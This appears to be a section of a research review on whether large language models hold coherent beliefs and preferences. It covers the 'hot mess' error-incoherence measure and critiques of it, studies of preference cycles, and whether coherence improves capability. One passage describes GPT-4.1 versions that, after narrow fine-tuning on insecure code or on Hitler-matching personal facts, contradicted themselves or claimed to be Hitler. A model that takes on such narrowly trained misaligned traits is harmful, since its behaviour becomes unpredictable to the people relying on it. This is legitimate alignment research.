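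Within every model, less coherent answers tended to be less accurate, partly because two different figures for the same probability can't both be right.

Following one rule of probability doesn't guarantee following others. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models, in part on the rule that two events can't be more likely together than either is alone. In English, Anthropic's two larger models never broke this rule, while its smaller Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time. But all five models failed 28% to 33% of the time when their probabilities should have moved steadily in one direction as a "dose" increased.

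### The "hot mess" measure

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent agents tend to be a "hot mess", whose behaviour is harder to explain by any single goal. He and his co-authors tested this idea in Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same tasks many times and divided the errors into bias, which is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average:

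error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a tower is 100 metres tall. A model that always outputs 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 98 half the time and 102 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 1, the highest possible. Yet the second model's answers are off by only 2 metres, compared with 10 for the first, and differ from each other by at most 4.

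Hägele and colleagues measured this in several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Larger models made fewer errors on all the multiple-choice questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but rose on the hardest, though the researchers describe that rise as noisy. It may have risen because bias shrank faster than variance, as in this made-up example.

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
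|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Large model | 10 | 20 | 30 | 67% |

The large model's answers vary half as much as the small model's, but its score is higher because its bias is less than half as large.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found that error-incoherence gives even stranger results on multiple-choice questions. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scores only 0.125. They also applied four simpler measures to the original data, including how often two attempts at a question disagree. On the hardest questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three families. So larger models seem to become more consistent on hard questions, and the rise in error-incoherence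 reflects only what kind of error remains.

Even a good measure of variability wouldn't measure logical incoherence. An agent that always gives rain and no rain a credence of 0.6 each never varies but is incoherent. A model that answers B in one attempt and C in the next may have consistent beliefs within each, since it usually starts each attempt with no memory of the last. RobertM (2026) complained in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the researchers switched between their technical definition of "incoherence" and its ordinary meaning. They used that word alone in their conference abstract but wrote "error-incoherence" in a later version of the paper.

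Variability can still ruin a plan that takes several attempts, as when Lewis missed his café because he wrote directions with one map and followed them with another. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer, even when comparing attempts at the same question. They expect failures on long tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish this. A model may reason for longer when it is already unsure, in which case uncertainty would cause both the long reasoning and the inconsistent answers.

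### Why the studies disagree

The main studies differ in what they count as a failure.

| Study | Models | What counts against a model | Trend in stronger or larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 | A cycle among three outcomes | Much less common |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | A cycle among three tasks | Less common, but less clearly so after filtering |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 10, in 16 versions | Any fall on a seven-version ladder | No clear trend |
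| Smolin and Wilder | 9 | Answers that a single belief can't predict | Less common |
| Hägele and colleagues | Qwen3 family, for the size trend | A large share of error from variance | Falls on easy questions, rises on the hardest |

More capable models do better on tests for cycles among three options and on questions about a single fact. The trend disappears in the ladder test, where one mistake spoils a long ordering. That test also compared model sizes within only one family. Size is a poor guide to ability because companies often train small models on the answers of larger ones. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that this training may even make the small models more coherent.

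Forced choices can also make a model look incoherent when it has no preference or the question is unclear. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison when offered one. They tried to avoid both problems by writing 175 clear questions that had high stakes or an obviously good answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the recent Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question.

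This is good evidence that current models rarely contradict themselves on simple, important questions, but it is weak evidence about harder ones. Companies train their models to give particular answers to many questions like those in the test, so the results may overstate how coherent the models are.

### Does coherence make a model more capable?

Comparisons between models can't show whether coherence causes ability, because the models differ in size, data and training, and better training could improve both coherence and ability. Ability tests also measure success at goals that people set for the model, such as passing an exam. Whether the model has consistent preferences, for example between parrots and museums, has no obvious bearing on its exam results.

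A better test is to change one model and measure the effect. Graham and colleagues examined versions of GPT-4.1 that had received extra training on narrow, peculiar material. One had learned harmless personal facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It often claimed to be Hitler, but it was just as likely to say the user was Hitler when asked "Who am I?" It scored 95% on a set of maths problems, compared with 94% for the original model. A model can evidently be very confused about identity and still be good at maths, perhaps because the maths doesn't depend on identity.

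Another version had learned to write insecure code. It contradicted itself often, and its maths score fell to 78%. When the researchers added more detailed reasoning to its training material, it contradicted itself less and its maths score rose to 93%. The simplest explanation is that the new material improved both, though greater coherence might have improved its maths.

Reducing variability reduces error. Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same, which means the total error also fell. But an agent can average its answers only if it can make several attempts before any of them takes effect, so it can't, for example, average emails it has already sent.

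*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods for training models to behave the same way when prompts differ only in irrelevant details. Researchers could test whether greater coherence improves performance by training one copy of a model with such methods, giving another copy the same amount of unrelated training, and comparing the two copies on new tasks. Those tasks would have to draw on many beliefs at once, or greater coherence would have little chance to help.
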